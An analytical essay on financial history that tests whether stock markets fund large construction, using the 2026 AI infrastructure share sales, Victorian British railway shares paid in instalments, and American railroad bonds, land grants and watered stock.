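# Are Stock Markets and Venture Capital Funding AI as Stock Markets Once Funded the Railways?

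## What it means for a stock market to fund construction

A stock market is where investors buy and sell shares, which are part-ownerships of companies. Companies can also sell newly created shares there and spend the money on railway track, power stations or data centres. Financial historians have long asked how much of the world's large-scale construction was funded this way. The question became topical on 1 June 2026, when Alphabet (2026), the parent company of Google, announced a share sale to help pay for computing infrastructure. The sale was soon expected to reach about $85 billion.

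The next day, in *Google Needs More Money*, the Bloomberg finance columnist Matt Levine (2026) placed the sale in a three-phase history of the stock market. In the first phase, a railroad's founders need money for track, so they sell stock to investors, who collect dividends if the railroad does well. In the second phase, which covers the 21st century until very recently, many of the most successful companies are websites that need little capital. Those that need a lot tend to raise it early from private investors, before selling shares to the public. Once profitable, they use the stock market mainly to buy back their own shares. Levine's example was Meta, the owner of Facebook, which had sold about $11.2 billion of stock in its history and bought back about $23.6 billion in the previous year.

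The third phase, Levine suggested, is perhaps the AI build-out. The leading companies again need enormous amounts of capital. Private investors can supply many tens of billions of dollars, but not unlimited amounts, and even a company that spends its buyback money on construction may not have enough. So companies return to the stock market, this time at valuations in the trillions.

Levine called the story stylised, and his own column contains a reason to doubt its first phase. Discussing data centres, he remarked that big infrastructure has traditionally relied on a good deal of debt. A railway that borrowed may have laid the same track as one that sold shares, but it doesn't fit the story. Testing the story therefore means distinguishing share sales from borrowing, although "funding" usually covers both.

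### Where a company's money comes from

A share gives its holder a claim on any profit left after the company has paid everyone else, but no right to repayment. A bond is a tradable loan to a company or government, with fixed interest and a repayment date. If a company fails, its bondholders are paid before its shareholders.

Companies also have internal funds, the cash they earn from their business and keep to invest. In an earlier column, *Investors Will Buy Anything Now*, Levine described two corporate life cycles. In one, a company raises money, does something profitable with it, returns the profits to its investors and eventually closes. In the other, it spends part of the profits on finding the next thing to do, uses the profits from that to fund the one after, and can continue indefinitely. A company of the second kind may build a great deal without ever asking its shareholders for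 more money.

Companies return profits to shareholders in two main ways. A dividend is a cash payment on every share. In a buyback, the company buys some of its own shares, so the shareholders who sell get cash and each remaining shareholder owns a larger fraction of the company.

Most trades on a stock exchange raise no money for the company whose shares are traded. When one pension fund buys Alphabet shares from another, the cash goes to the seller. In a new issue, by contrast, the company creates shares or bonds, sells them and keeps the proceeds. The economist John Kay, who reviewed Britain's equity markets for its government, told a pensions conference that such markets are now "primarily secondary markets", meaning markets for trading existing shares, the trade magazine IPE reported. He thought them almost irrelevant as a source of new money for British industry.

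An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. It can include both new shares, which raise cash for the company, and existing shares sold by founders and early backers, who keep the proceeds. The company therefore receives at most the IPO's headline size. Many early backers are venture capital funds, which are private funds that buy stakes in young companies and aim to sell them within about ten years.

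### The accounting identity

Every sum a company spends has to come from somewhere, and this gives an equation that holds for any company in any year:

**capital expenditure = operating cash flow − dividends − buybacks + net borrowing + new shares sold − increase in cash**

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as track, cables, buildings and computers. Operating cash flow is the cash the business brings in after its running costs. Net borrowing is new loans and bonds minus repayments of old ones. The equation leaves out takeovers and a few smaller items, which company accounts list separately.

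It follows from the simpler fact that the change in a company's cash equals what came in minus what went out. Huang and Ritter (2020), in *Corporate cash shortfalls and financing decisions*, rearrange the same identity to work out how much cash a company would have had left if it had raised nothing from outside. They subtract the year's net borrowing and net share sales from the company's cash at the end of the year. If the result is zero or less, the company could not have paid for what it did without outside money.

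Northgate, a hypothetical company, spends 100 on new plant in each of two years. In the first year, it is a mature business with large profits. In the second, its profits have collapsed, it has stopped buying back shares, and it raises money on the stock market.

| | Year one: mostly profits | Year two: mostly new shares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating cash flow | 130 | 30 |
| minus dividends | 10 | 5 |
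| minus buybacks | 30 | 0 |
| plus net borrowing | 10 | 10 |
| plus new shares sold | 0 | 80 |
| minus increase in cash | 0 | 15 |
| **Capital expenditure** | **100** | **100** |

The plant is the same size in both years. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, drops from 30 to −70, and shareholders go from receiving 40 to supplying a net 75. The table does not include Northgate's share price, which could have tripled in year one without adding to any line.

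Suppose that in year one Northgate had wanted to spend 130 instead of 100. It could have paid for the extra plant by cancelling its buybacks, without selling any shares. Net share issuance, which is new shares sold for cash minus shares bought back or retired for cash, would have risen from −30 to zero, although no investor had put in any money. A rise in the national figure can likewise reflect fewer buybacks. In the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*, net share issuance by American nonfinancial companies was −$611.0 billion in 2023, −$398.0 billion in 2024 and −$304.1 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it turned positive, at an annual rate of $124.4 billion. *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $612.8 billion for US companies in the second quarter. This is probably also an annual rate, which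 would mean about $153 billion in the quarter itself. The article attributes the change both to AI companies selling shares, which raises new money from investors, and to technology companies cutting their buybacks, which does not.

The identity can't show which unit of Northgate's money bought which machine, because cash is interchangeable, and in year two some of the money stayed in the bank. Huang and Ritter studied 124,058 annual records of American companies from 1972 to 2013 and found that an extra dollar raised from shares was associated with 62.9 cents more cash at the end of the year, compared with 18.9 cents for an extra dollar borrowed. They interpret much of this as money held for the next year or two, since selling shares is expensive and companies prefer not to do it often. A large share sale can therefore come well before the construction it pays for.

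An identity also cannot show what would have happened without the outside finance. Given what they actually spent, 53.9% of the companies that sold shares would have run out of cash by the end of the year without it. But some of them presumably spent more because they had raised more. When Huang and Ritter instead used the previous year's cash flow as a forecast, the figure fell to 44.4%.

Their results also suggest which companies are likely to sell shares. Among companies that would otherwise have run out of cash that year, 48.2% of the unprofitable ones sold shares, compared with 18.3% of the profitable ones. Borrowing was more common among the profitable companies, at 70.1% compared with 53.2% of the unprofitable ones. (Some companies did both.) Huang and Ritter argue that a profitable company with a temporary cash shortfall, typically from buying physical assets, can borrow against those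 assets and repay the loan from later earnings. A company facing years of losses would use up its capacity to borrow, so it sells shares.

By that reasoning, most construction should be financed with debt, because buildings and track make good collateral. A new railway is harder to classify, since it has plenty of collateral once the line is built but no earnings until trains run. The study cannot settle that case because it excludes utilities and companies that have recently gone public, which are similar to the companies that build a first network.

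### Three ways a stock market can help building

A stock market funds construction directly when investors buy new shares and the company spends the money on building. The 80 in Northgate's second year is funding of this kind.

A stock market can also help by letting earlier investors sell their stakes. Say a venture fund puts 20 into a young company, the company spends it on a laboratory, and six years later the fund sells its stake to the public for 100. The public's 100 goes to the fund and pays for no construction, but the fund might not have invested its 20 without the hope of that sale. The economist William Lazonick (2017), in *The Functions of the Stock Market and the Fallacies of Shareholder Value*, counts this among the stock market's main functions and calls it "creation". He argues that the prospect of an IPO within three to five years can draw private money into new companies.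 Kay (2012), in *UK Equity Markets and Long-term Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in Britain, where most listed companies paid for their projects from their own cash and the few that issued new shares often did so to let early investors sell.

High share prices help in a third way, even when the company sells no shares to investors. Suppose a company has 400 shares and wants to raise 80. At a price of 1, it must sell 80 new shares, and the existing owners' stake falls to 83%. At a price of 4, it must sell only 20, and they keep 95%. Managers who would refuse the first deal may well accept the second. Lenders also worry less, because a company with a high market value can sell shares to repay them if its business disappoints. Such a company can also pay staff and buy other companies with shares, which saves cash for construction. Levine pointed out that the rise in AI companies' valuations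 over the preceding few years had not in itself brought the companies any money. It did mean that existing owners gave up much less of their companies in later share sales.

Strictly speaking, the stock market funds construction only when investors buy new shares, because that is the only case in which money passes from the market to the builder. In the other two cases, a venture fund or a bondholder supplied the cash and took the risk of losing it, so crediting the stock market with that money would count it twice. It would also make the three-phase story impossible to refute, since share prices or the hope of an eventual sale help almost any large project in a country with a stock exchange. These looser kinds of help are real and may at times matter more than the cash, but they need separate evidence.

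On the strict meaning, Lazonick almost entirely rejects the first phase of the story. He argues that raising cash was never the American stock market's main function. In the merger wave of the 1890s and early 1900s, as he tells it, investment banks led by J. P. Morgan combined the leading firms of an industry, issued bonds to pay off the founders and their private partners, and then gradually sold shares in the combined company to the public. The factories already existed, and the stock market allowed their builders to leave and salaried managers to take over.

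Lazonick's argument is strong for manufacturing but weaker against Levine's example, because his history begins with the industrial mergers, after the great railway booms. Kay's wording is easier to reconcile with the old story than Lazonick's, because Kay wrote that British equity markets are "no longer" a significant source of funds for new investment, which implies that they once were.

Lazonick's other main evidence is that American companies as a whole have for decades paid out more through buybacks and takeovers than they raised from new shares. That total can hide the money new companies raise. If old companies buy back shares worth 300 and new ones sell shares worth 100, net issuance is −200, but the new companies still have 100 to build with. Many economists defend buybacks as a way of moving money from companies that have run out of projects to companies that have some. Lazonick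 answers that young companies raise little compared with the buybacks, and that a company cannot "return" capital its shareholders never supplied. Whether the sums raised are small may depend on whether the boom is in software or railways. National totals can't show this, so the evidence has to come from particular building booms.

### Five questions for each building boom

The same questions fit a Victorian railway and an AI data centre:

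1. How much money did the builders raise? Sums from 1845 and 2026 mean little side by side, so the useful measure is the size of the spending relative to the economy of its day.
2. Through which instruments did they raise it? The three-phase story depends mostly on this one. New shares count for it, while bonds, bank loans and internal funds count against it.
3. Who supplied the money? Local savers, foreign investors, governments, private funds and the builders' own suppliers have all done so at one time or another, and they differ in how much they can afford to lose.
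4. What did the investors get back? Shareholders and bondholders in the same company can fare very differently, and so can people who bought early and people who bought at the peak.
5. What remained standing? Investors can lose everything on a line that goes on carrying trains for a century, so a bad answer to the fourth question does not imply a bad answer here. The reverse also happens: early shareholders can sell out at a profit from a network that nobody ends up using.

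## British railways, 1830–1850: shares paid for in instalments

Britain's first railways are the strongest historical case for the first phase of Levine's story. By 1850 private companies had 6,621 miles of line open and had invested about £246 million, most of it from selling shares. Investment peaked in 1847, at about 7% of GDP. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) points out that governments in other countries helped to pay for railways, whereas British companies raised nearly everything from private individuals. No pension funds or mutual funds bought the shares and no investment banks underwrote them, so companies advertised for shareholders in newspapers.

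Railway shareholders rarely paid the full price at the start. They bought partly paid shares, putting down a small deposit and committing to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on.

### From prospectus to dividend

To start a new line, a provisional committee of promoters published a prospectus giving the route, the capital they wanted and the deposit on each share. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how investors then applied for shares by sending in a reference as to their standing, though by 1845 this had become a formality. If the committee allotted them shares, they paid a deposit of about 10% and received scrip, a certificate that entitled the bearer to shares if Parliament approved the company. The law did not allow trade in scrip, but a busy market in it grew up.

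Each railway needed its own Act of Parliament, mainly because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters had to submit their plans by 30 November, with a contract in which named subscribers promised 75% of the capital. A committee of MPs examined the scheme the following year. Many schemes failed at this stage, after spending their deposits on surveyors and lawyers.

An Act of Parliament turned the scheme into a company, which could then make calls, or demands for instalments, on its shareholders. It might call for £3 or £5 on a £50 share every few months until the holder had paid the full £50. Construction usually began about a year after the Act and took several more years. A new company had no revenue for dividends until trains ran.

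Some shareholders stopped paying. By 1843, one early line, the Cheltenham and Great Western, had confiscated nearly a quarter of its 7,500 issued shares for unpaid calls (Gareth Campbell, *Bubbles and Leverage*, 2010). Under a general Act of 1845, a company could sue anyone who was two months late with a call, or begin to confiscate the shares and sell them.

The calls also blur the distinction between a new issue and ordinary trading. The buyer of a partly paid share paid the seller, as in any other trade, but also took over the duty to pay the remaining calls. Trading in these shares therefore determined who would pay for further construction.

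### Loans and preference shares

Companies could also borrow. Wang (1918), in *Legislative Regulation of Railway Finance in England*, explains that Parliament gradually limited public companies' borrowing to a third of their share capital. A railway with £3 million of shares could therefore borrow up to £1 million, so debt could make up at most a quarter of its total capital. Companies usually borrowed through mortgages and debentures, which are bonds secured on a company's property or income. For railways, the security was the track and the tolls, and it did not include the trains until 1867.

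Railway companies borrowed close to the legal limit. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) estimates that about three-quarters of railway investment in the late 1830s came from shares and one-quarter from debt, with companies relying even more on shares in their first years. The Great Northern, incorporated in 1846 to run from London to York, had £5.6 million in shares and £1.8 million in loans, according to *Great Northern Railway Company*, an entry in Scripoworld's catalogue of old share certificates. Loans were therefore 24% of the total. Some companies also issued loan notes without legal authority until an Act of 1844 suppressed them, so the true proportion of debt was probably a little higher than the law implies.

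Preference shares complicate the count. They carry a fixed dividend, which the company must pay before ordinary shareholders get anything, so their holders are closer to lenders. Scripoworld records that the East Anglian Railway, formed in 1847, came to have £1.6 million of share capital, including about £566,000 in preference shares, and a further £345,000 in loans. Ordinary shares made up only 53% of its funding. It was a weak company and perhaps an extreme case.

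British railways relied heavily on shares partly because Parliament strictly regulated their finances, and not only because investors preferred shares. American railroads, which never faced such strict regulation, relied far more on bonds.

### A £20 share for £2

Suppose a company issues £20 shares and asks for £2 now, so the buyer still owes £18. If investors come to think a fully paid share would be worth £22, the partly paid one should trade at about £4, because whoever buys it also takes on the £18. A 10% rise in the value of the railway has then doubled the original holder's money.

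| Value of a fully paid £20 share | Gain or loss if paid in full | Price with £2 paid and £18 owed | Gain or loss on the £2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| £22 | +10% | £4 | +100% |
| £20 | 0% | £2 | 0% |
| £19 | −5% | £1 | −50% |
| £18 | −10% | £0 | −100% |
| £15 | −25% | −£3 | −250% |

The table ignores interest on the £18. The situation in the last row did occur: Odlyzko reports that around 1840 some holders paid buyers to take their shares, to escape the calls.

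Small deposits also let people promise money they did not have. With £200, an investor could buy ten of these shares outright, or pay the deposit on a hundred and owe another £1,800.

### The boom of the 1830s

The Liverpool and Manchester, the first modern passenger railway, opened in 1830 and did well. In the mid-1830s Parliament authorised 59 more railways, with a nominal capital of £36.4 million. Share prices jumped in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed. Unlike in an ordinary bubble, the companies kept calling for instalments after the collapse and most shareholders kept paying, through a depression and a banking crisis. Costs ran far over the estimates. Odlyzko (2012) calculates in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* that investors had put in about £70 million by the time the lines were finished.

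For years, many shareholders held shares worth less than they had paid in. In January 1840, shareholders in a large group of the main lines, excluding the three best, had paid in £18.0 million for shares worth £14.9 million. A Bristol and Exeter share on which the holder had paid £40 was worth £15.

Odlyzko traces an investment in one £50 share of the London and South Western railway, which required an initial deposit of £2. By June 1835 the holder had paid £10, and the share was worth £5.50. The company then overspent and added a branch line, and it covered the extra expense with loans and with new shares offered to existing holders. A holder who took up every offer and paid every instalment had invested £95.50 by the end of 1843, nearly twice the original £50 commitment, and owned shares worth £172. In late 1844 those shares were paying dividends at an annual rate of 9.7% on the money invested,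 while government bonds yielded about 3%.

That line did better than most. Dividends across 52 established railways averaged 4.3% of paid-up capital in early 1843, compared with the 10 to 15% promoters had talked of, and then rose. Odlyzko judges the 1830s boom a success for its investors, though not a triumphant one.

I think the verdict is right as of 1845, but shareholders who held on until 1850 lost much of their gains to the next boom.

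### The mania of the 1840s

Good harvests, low interest rates and rising traffic started the next boom in 1843. Parliament authorised 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and 1,354 in 1847. The boom was larger than these totals show, since *The Times* counted 1,263 new projects in 1845 alone and most never got an Act of Parliament. Share prices peaked in August 1845.

Campbell collected daily prices for the railway securities listed in London from 1843 to 1850, using the tables in the *Railway Times*. The data cover 868 securities of 442 companies, and he excluded preference shares. His figures for the new railways show that investors had paid in little of the money when enthusiasm was greatest.

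| End of year | New railways listed | Full price of their shares (£m) | Paid so far (£m) | Proportion paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1844 | 44 | 39.6 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 1845 | 186 | 158.0 | 15.6 | 10% |
| 1846 | 112 | 129.0 | 24.8 | 19% |
| 1847 | 81 | 94.4 | 36.0 | 38% |
| 1848 | 69 | 79.0 | 48.5 | 61% |
| 1850 | 60 | 69.4 | 53.9 | 78% |

By the end of 1845, investors had paid in enough to build fewer than 19 of the 186 railways. The number of listed railways then fell as companies failed, merged or left the exchange.

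Were these shares really leveraged bets, as the £20 example suggests? Campbell tested this by treating them as futures, which are contracts to buy something later at a price fixed now. If that is how investors saw them, a simple relation should hold between a company's fully paid and partly paid shares:

**fully paid price = partly paid price + K × e^(−(r − q)t)**

Here K is the money still owed, t is the time until it is due, r is the interest rate and q is an adjustment for dividends. If £18 is due in two years, the interest rate is 3% and there are no dividends, the debt has a present value of £16.95.

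He found 17 pairs of shares in which the same company had both fully paid and partly paid shares listed with equal dividend rights. The raw prices moved together over the long run in only 4 pairs, but in 15 once he added the discounted debt to the partly paid price. That is good evidence, though all 17 pairs came from established railways such as the Great Western. New companies had no fully paid shares to compare.

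Some investors treated the shares more like options, which give the holder the right but not the obligation to pay. Campbell found that, four months after a call, the default rate was 8.5% when the share was worth more than the call and 19.0% when it was worth less. Even when the call was not worth paying, about four-fifths of the money still came in, presumably partly because of the threat of a lawsuit.

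The leverage explains much of the frenzy. People who subscribed to a new railway in 1845 and sold on the first day of trading made an average of 107%, after adjusting for market movements. Campbell estimates in *Deriving the railway mania* (2013) that they would have made about 7% if they had paid for the shares in full. At the peak, a person who had subscribed to every new company was up 174%. The equivalent gain on fully paid shares was between 12% and 18% if the partly paid shares are treated as futures, and lower if they are treated as options. Campbell argues that the small deposits amplified the promotion boom because investors could back many schemes at once.

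Campbell examined 971 calls for instalments and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7%, relative to other railways' shares, in the week of a call. In 1848 the average was 16.1%. He attributes the falls to people selling some shares to pay the calls on others. Over five weeks the average fall was only 4.7%, so about half of the 9.7% fall was temporary. This fits a shortage of cash better than a change of mind about the railway.

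Railway spending peaked at £43.9 million in 1847, two years after share prices did. During the boom, investors agreed to pay for shares in instalments, and most of the cash came later, from shareholders who could no longer easily refuse to pay. A company that had to sell new shares each year to keep building would probably have stopped in 1846.

By April 1850 railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends did not help shareholders in the established lines much. Campbell (2012) calculates in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* that someone who held these shares from the start of 1843 to the end of 1850 gained less than 7% in total, including dividends, compared with 57% on a sample of other companies. Someone who bought at the peak lost about 44%. Dividends on the established lines fell from 7.3% of paid-up capital in July 1847 to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

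The new track was a large part of the problem. Parliament approved 8,592 miles in the three sessions from 1845 to 1847. Companies formally abandoned 1,560 of them, and by the early 1850s they had built only about 4,000. Even this much track was more than the traffic could support. Between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest railways more than doubled their mileage, but their receipts rose by only 44%.

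In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, Campbell and Turner (2015) compared the networks of 1843 and 1850, station by station. The districts that gained their first railway in those years had far fewer people than the districts already served. Competition had also increased. In 1843, passengers had no alternative rail route on 67% of the stretches of line between neighbouring stations, but by 1850 this had fallen to 29%. Established companies joined in the building because they would have lost traffic to rivals anyway if they had stayed out, though they might all have been better off if nobody had expanded.

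The track remained, and traffic eventually grew to match it. Receipts per mile fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848, then recovered to near the 1845 level by 1855. Original shareholders who had sold in 1849 did not benefit from the recovery.

### Who subscribed

Popular accounts of the mania feature widows, clergymen and other innocent investors, most famously Charlotte Brontë. Her shares in the York and North Midland were originally priced at £50, rose to £120, and stood at £20 in late 1849.

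Campbell and Turner checked this picture against two lists printed by Parliament. One lists everybody who subscribed to 209 schemes in the year to November 1844, and the other lists those who put £2,000 or more into any of 556 schemes in the following year. Women and clergymen together supplied 1.2% of the capital, and working-class subscribers about 0.1%. Merchants supplied 30.7%, while gentlemen, nobles and military officers, whose knowledge of business is harder to judge, supplied 34.3%. The top 1% of investors provided nearly a third of the money.

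Many subscribers had also bought shares before. Of those living in Scotland, at least 30.6% held shares in Scottish banks, and the real figure must be higher because the matching missed many people. Odlyzko writes that most of the mania's investors were new to shares. The Scottish figure makes that doubtful for subscribers but does not quite refute it.

The peak-year list started at £2,000, so it could hardly include a household like the Brontës', which lived on about £200 a year. Subscribers could also sell their shares, so the people who ended up paying the calls may have been different. The only shareholder registers that Campbell and Turner could find from before, during and after the boom belonged to the Great Western, an established line. They show many new shareholders between 1845 and 1848, most of whom lost money. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely than merchants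 to be among these newcomers. So experienced people launched the boom but did not necessarily bear its losses.

There were frauds, especially at companies run by George Hudson, the "Railway King". But promoters do not seem to have swindled other investors generally, since that would have left the promoters richer. Members of the provisional committees put up 32.4% of all the capital. Their investments did no better than other people's on the first day of trading, and the lines they picked did worse in the long run. Directors of established railways did pick lines that lasted better, but this looks more like knowledge of the trade than fraud.

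### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko calls the mania a collective hallucination. He argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would be too little traffic to produce the profits of around 10% that investors hoped for.

His tables allow a rough check. In 1843, with most of the 1830s lines open, British railways took in £4.5 million on £67.5 million of invested capital. Revenue was therefore 6.7% of capital, before paying for coal, wages or repairs. The average railway can't have been earning close to 10%, and the first lines had already taken the best routes.

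A calculation based on mileage gives a similar result. In 1845 about 2,440 miles of railway earned roughly £2,500 a mile. If companies had built every line that Parliament sanctioned from 1845 to 1847, total receipts would have had to rise to four and a half times their 1845 level, or about £27.6 million, for each mile to earn as much as before. Receipts had been growing very fast, by 16% a year, but even at that rate they would have taken ten years to reach this total. They were still only £26.4 million in 1860.

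But this is a little unfair to someone buying in August 1845, before Parliament approved the enormous 1846 batch of lines. For the lines authorised by then, the same calculation gives a wait of about six years. That bet was optimistic but not crazy, because fare cuts had brought a surge of passengers. Third-class traffic on the ten largest railways nearly tripled between 1843 and 1846. People who subscribed that autumn had less excuse, because the newspapers were full of advertisements for competing lines. Odlyzko (2016) adds that people at the time wanted direct lines between all the major cities at once, which guaranteed duplication.

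Campbell (2010), *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* and Campbell's 2012 article compare established railways with banks, insurers, canals and other companies in each of 417 weeks. The 2012 article tests whether railway shares had unusually low dividend yields (the dividend divided by the price) after allowing for each company's size, its risk and the growth of its dividends over the next few years. Such a yield would mean that investors were overpaying for railways as such.

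When he ignored future growth, railways looked overpriced in 80 weeks, but when he allowed for the next two years of growth, they looked overpriced in none. In 2010 he concluded that there had been no bubble in the economist's sense. By 2012 he was writing more cautiously of "myopic rationality", because he found 41 weeks of overpricing when he allowed for six years of growth instead of two. Investors had forecast the next couple of years well but missed what came after.

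I find the two-year result less reassuring than it sounds. A share is a claim on dividends for as long as the company lasts, and railway dividends were still rising at a horizon of about two years. The test also assumes that investors foresaw those two years correctly. And dividends made the railways look more profitable than they were, because the companies kept the capital for unfinished branches in separate accounts. Odlyzko cites a study that put the return on all railway equity at only 5.1% in 1844 and falling from then on, while dividends kept rising until 1847.

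More importantly for the funding of construction, the test leaves out the new railways, which had no dividends to compare. In *Bubbles and Leverage*, Campbell calculates that even at the peak they needed to pay only 5.3% on their capital to match the yield on other companies. By that standard their shares were cheap, since they promised an average of 7.9% in their prospectuses and established lines were soon paying over 7%.

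This is Campbell's best argument against Odlyzko, since it shows that buyers were not paying a price that required 10%. But 5.3% is a lower bound, as Campbell says, because it leaves out the years without dividends and the extra risk. It was also slightly more than the existing railways were earning on their equity, and they had better routes and less competition. So Odlyzko seems right about the new lines, although their prices were less mistaken than "hallucination" suggests. Campbell is more persuasive on the established lines, whose shareholders in mid-1845 could not have foreseen the potato blight or the financial crisis of 1847.

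Subscribers had paid a tenth of the share price and owed the rest, so even a modest error was enough to do great damage. The damage put investors off ordinary railway shares. By 1860 hardly anyone wanted them, even though many towns still wanted a railway, and companies turned to bonds and preference shares instead.

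## American railroads, 1830–1900: bonds, land grants and foreign savings

American railroads turned to bonds earlier than British ones did, and many also had financial help from governments. Even so, about half of their capital at the end of the 19th century was stock (the American word for shares), but that figure counts stock at face value, and investors had paid cash for only part of it. Some companies gave stock to people who sold or bought their bonds, and some gave it to bondholders after a bankruptcy in place of repayment. The figure is therefore weaker evidence for the first phase of Levine's story than it seems.

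### Public money and local shareholders

American promoters most wanted to copy the Erie Canal, which New York State built between 1817 and 1825 to link the Hudson River to Lake Erie. The state raised most of the money by selling bonds. According to Catskill Archive's *Early Railway Financiering*, the canal's success made state aid for transport popular, although several legislatures at first gave money to canals much more readily than to railways.

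The Baltimore and Ohio, the first important American railway company, did sell stock. Baltimore wanted the trade of the West, so the city and the state of Maryland bought shares alongside private citizens. Daggett's *Railroad Reorganization* (1908) reports that the company had $7 million of stock and only $985,000 of bonds in 1844, 17 years after its charter. This is close to what Levine describes, except that governments were among the shareholders. By 1849 the company's loans had grown to half the size of its stock.

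Other companies borrowed abroad from the start. In the 1830s, promoters who needed money from outside their region went to Philadelphia, where the banker Nicholas Biddle and his associates arranged the sale of bonds in London. Chandler (1954), in *Patterns of American Railroad Finance, 1830–50*, describes how this arrangement broke down when Biddle's former bank failed in 1841. Boston then became the centre of railroad finance, and railroads raised money mainly by selling common stock (ordinary shares). The idea that stock markets funded the railways therefore fits the 1840s best, when New England investors were putting money into railroads.

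### Why bonds won

The country had 7,355 miles of railroad in 1850 and 24,476 in 1857. In the 1850s construction moved to Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and Wisconsin, where land was plentiful but cash was scarce, so most of the money for the western lines had to come from the eastern cities or Europe.

Distant investors had no good way to check what a railroad's managers were doing, which mattered more to shareholders than to bondholders. If a railroad earns $100,000 and its managers report $60,000, they have cheated the shareholders, who are entitled to whatever is left after debts are paid. A bondholder who is owed $50,000 gets it either way, and needs to examine the books only if the payment doesn't arrive. A mortgage on the track also gives bondholders something to claim in court. Riddiough and Thompson (2012), in *Déjà vu All Over Again*, use this argument to explain why risky western railroads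 borrowed so much, even though a business with high fixed costs and uncertain revenue should normally avoid debt.

Investors had good reason to distrust the railroads' accounts. Railroads did not deduct depreciation, the wearing out of track and engines, from their profits. Some paid wages in shares worth less than their face value but recorded the shares at face value. Riddiough and Thompson corrected the 1857 accounts of 17 railroads, using a contemporary estimate that 5.22% of the assets wore out each year. After depreciation and interest, more than half had lost money. Yet most had been paying dividends of 6% or more, apparently out of money they had just raised.

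Ten of the 17 railroads had debts equal to more than half of their capital. Three old New England lines had little debt, while the Illinois Central had borrowed almost all of its capital, since it could mortgage a large federal land grant as well as its track. That pattern fits the argument about distance, but two other Massachusetts railroads also had heavy debts, probably because they were still building after the financial panic of 1837, when stock was hard to sell. *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929* (Schiffman, 2001) adds that underwriting stock was very expensive. American railroads also faced looser legal limits on borrowing than British ones.

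Foreign investors held a large part of the railroads' debt, though estimates differ. Riddiough and Thompson cite one estimate that foreign money financed more than half of the roughly $400 million of railroad bonds outstanding in the mid-1850s. They also cite a figure of $160 million for all foreign holdings of railroad securities in 1857, which would be at most 40% of the bonds.

A financial panic began in August 1857 with the failure of the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company, which had lent heavily to western railroads. By 1860, five of the 17 railroads could not pay their debts and were in receivership, run by court appointees. Nine others were in some degree of trouble.

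### Stock that brought in little cash

Companies that built with borrowed money still issued stock, because stockholders elected the directors, who awarded the construction contracts. Since bondholders supplied most of the cash, promoters could control a railroad with little of their own money.

Wisconsin railroads sold stock to farmers who had no money. A farmer mortgaged his land to the railroad in exchange for shares. The railroad then sold the mortgages, or securities backed by them, to investors in the East and spent the proceeds on construction. It recorded a sale of stock, although the cash came from loans secured on farms.

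National totals have the same weakness. The Census Bureau counted $2.61 billion of railroad stock in 1880. The *Capitalization* chapter of *The Economics of Railroad Construction* puts total railway capital that year at $5.11 billion, so stock was about 51% of it. By Schiffman's figures, the proportion was 49% in 1890. Hopkins and Bond's *Capitalization Of Railway Property* records $6.16 billion of stock and $6.44 billion of long-term debt in June 1903, so stock was still 49%.

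Ulmer (1954), in *The Flow of Money Capital*, gives figures that can be used to estimate roughly how much of this stock investors had paid for in the 1880s. Between mid-1880 and mid-1890 the railroads' balance sheets recorded $3.51 billion of new investment in track and equipment, but Ulmer separately estimates that the railroads spent only $2.75 billion. He attributes the gap of about $760 million mainly to write-ups, in which a company raises the recorded value of its property without spending anything. A company that wrote up its track could issue stock against the extra value and still balance its books.

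Suppose that all the write-ups matched stock issued for no cash:

| Securities issued, 1880–90 | Face value ($ million) | Minus write-ups ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stock | 1,755 | 994 |
| Bonds | 2,241 | 2,241 |
| Stock as a proportion of the total | 44% | 31% |

The 31% is only a guide. Railroads also sold bonds below face value, so some of the $760 million probably belongs on the bond line, which would raise the proportion of stock, but part of the stock had gone to former bondholders. Either way, selling stock probably brought in several hundred million dollars over the decade, much less than bonds did.

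Retained profits supplied only 2% of the railroads' funds in that decade, so almost all the money came from outside investors and lenders. Spending averaged about $275 million a year, or roughly 2% of national output. Britain reached 7% in 1847, but that was a single peak year rather than a ten-year average.

### Land grants and the Northern Pacific

Congress gave loans and land to western railroads, including the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific, which completed the first transcontinental line in 1869. The government lent the two companies government bonds, at $16,000 a mile on the plains and up to $48,000 a mile in the mountains. The companies sold the bonds for cash and had to repay the government after 30 years.

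The Northern Pacific, chartered in 1864 to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific, received land but no loan. For each mile of track it was to receive 12,800 acres in the states and 25,600 acres in the territories. *History of Public Land Law Development* gives an estimate of 45 million acres for the entire grant, an area larger than Missouri. But the company received title only as it finished each 25-mile stretch, and the land was worth little until settlers arrived, so the company still needed cash to start building.

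The charter also provides an unusual test of whether such a railroad could sell stock, because it authorised a million shares and prohibited the company from mortgaging the line without the consent of Congress. The first president, Josiah Perham, therefore had to look for shareholders. His attempts in 1865 "prove futile", according to the chronology in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Unregistered Letters Received and Related Records*. The company then lobbied unsuccessfully for a federal subsidy. Congress allowed it to mortgage the railroad in 1869 and the land in 1870, and construction began that year.

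By then the company had an agreement with Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker famous for selling government bonds to the public during the Civil War. His firm would sell $100 million of Northern Pacific bonds paying 7.3% interest. For each $1,000 bond, the company received $880 and owed $73 a year, so it was paying 8.3% on the money it received. Cooke's firm also received $200 of stock for every $1,000 of bonds it sold. Daggett writes that most of the company's stock was to go to Cooke's firm and its partners as a bonus.

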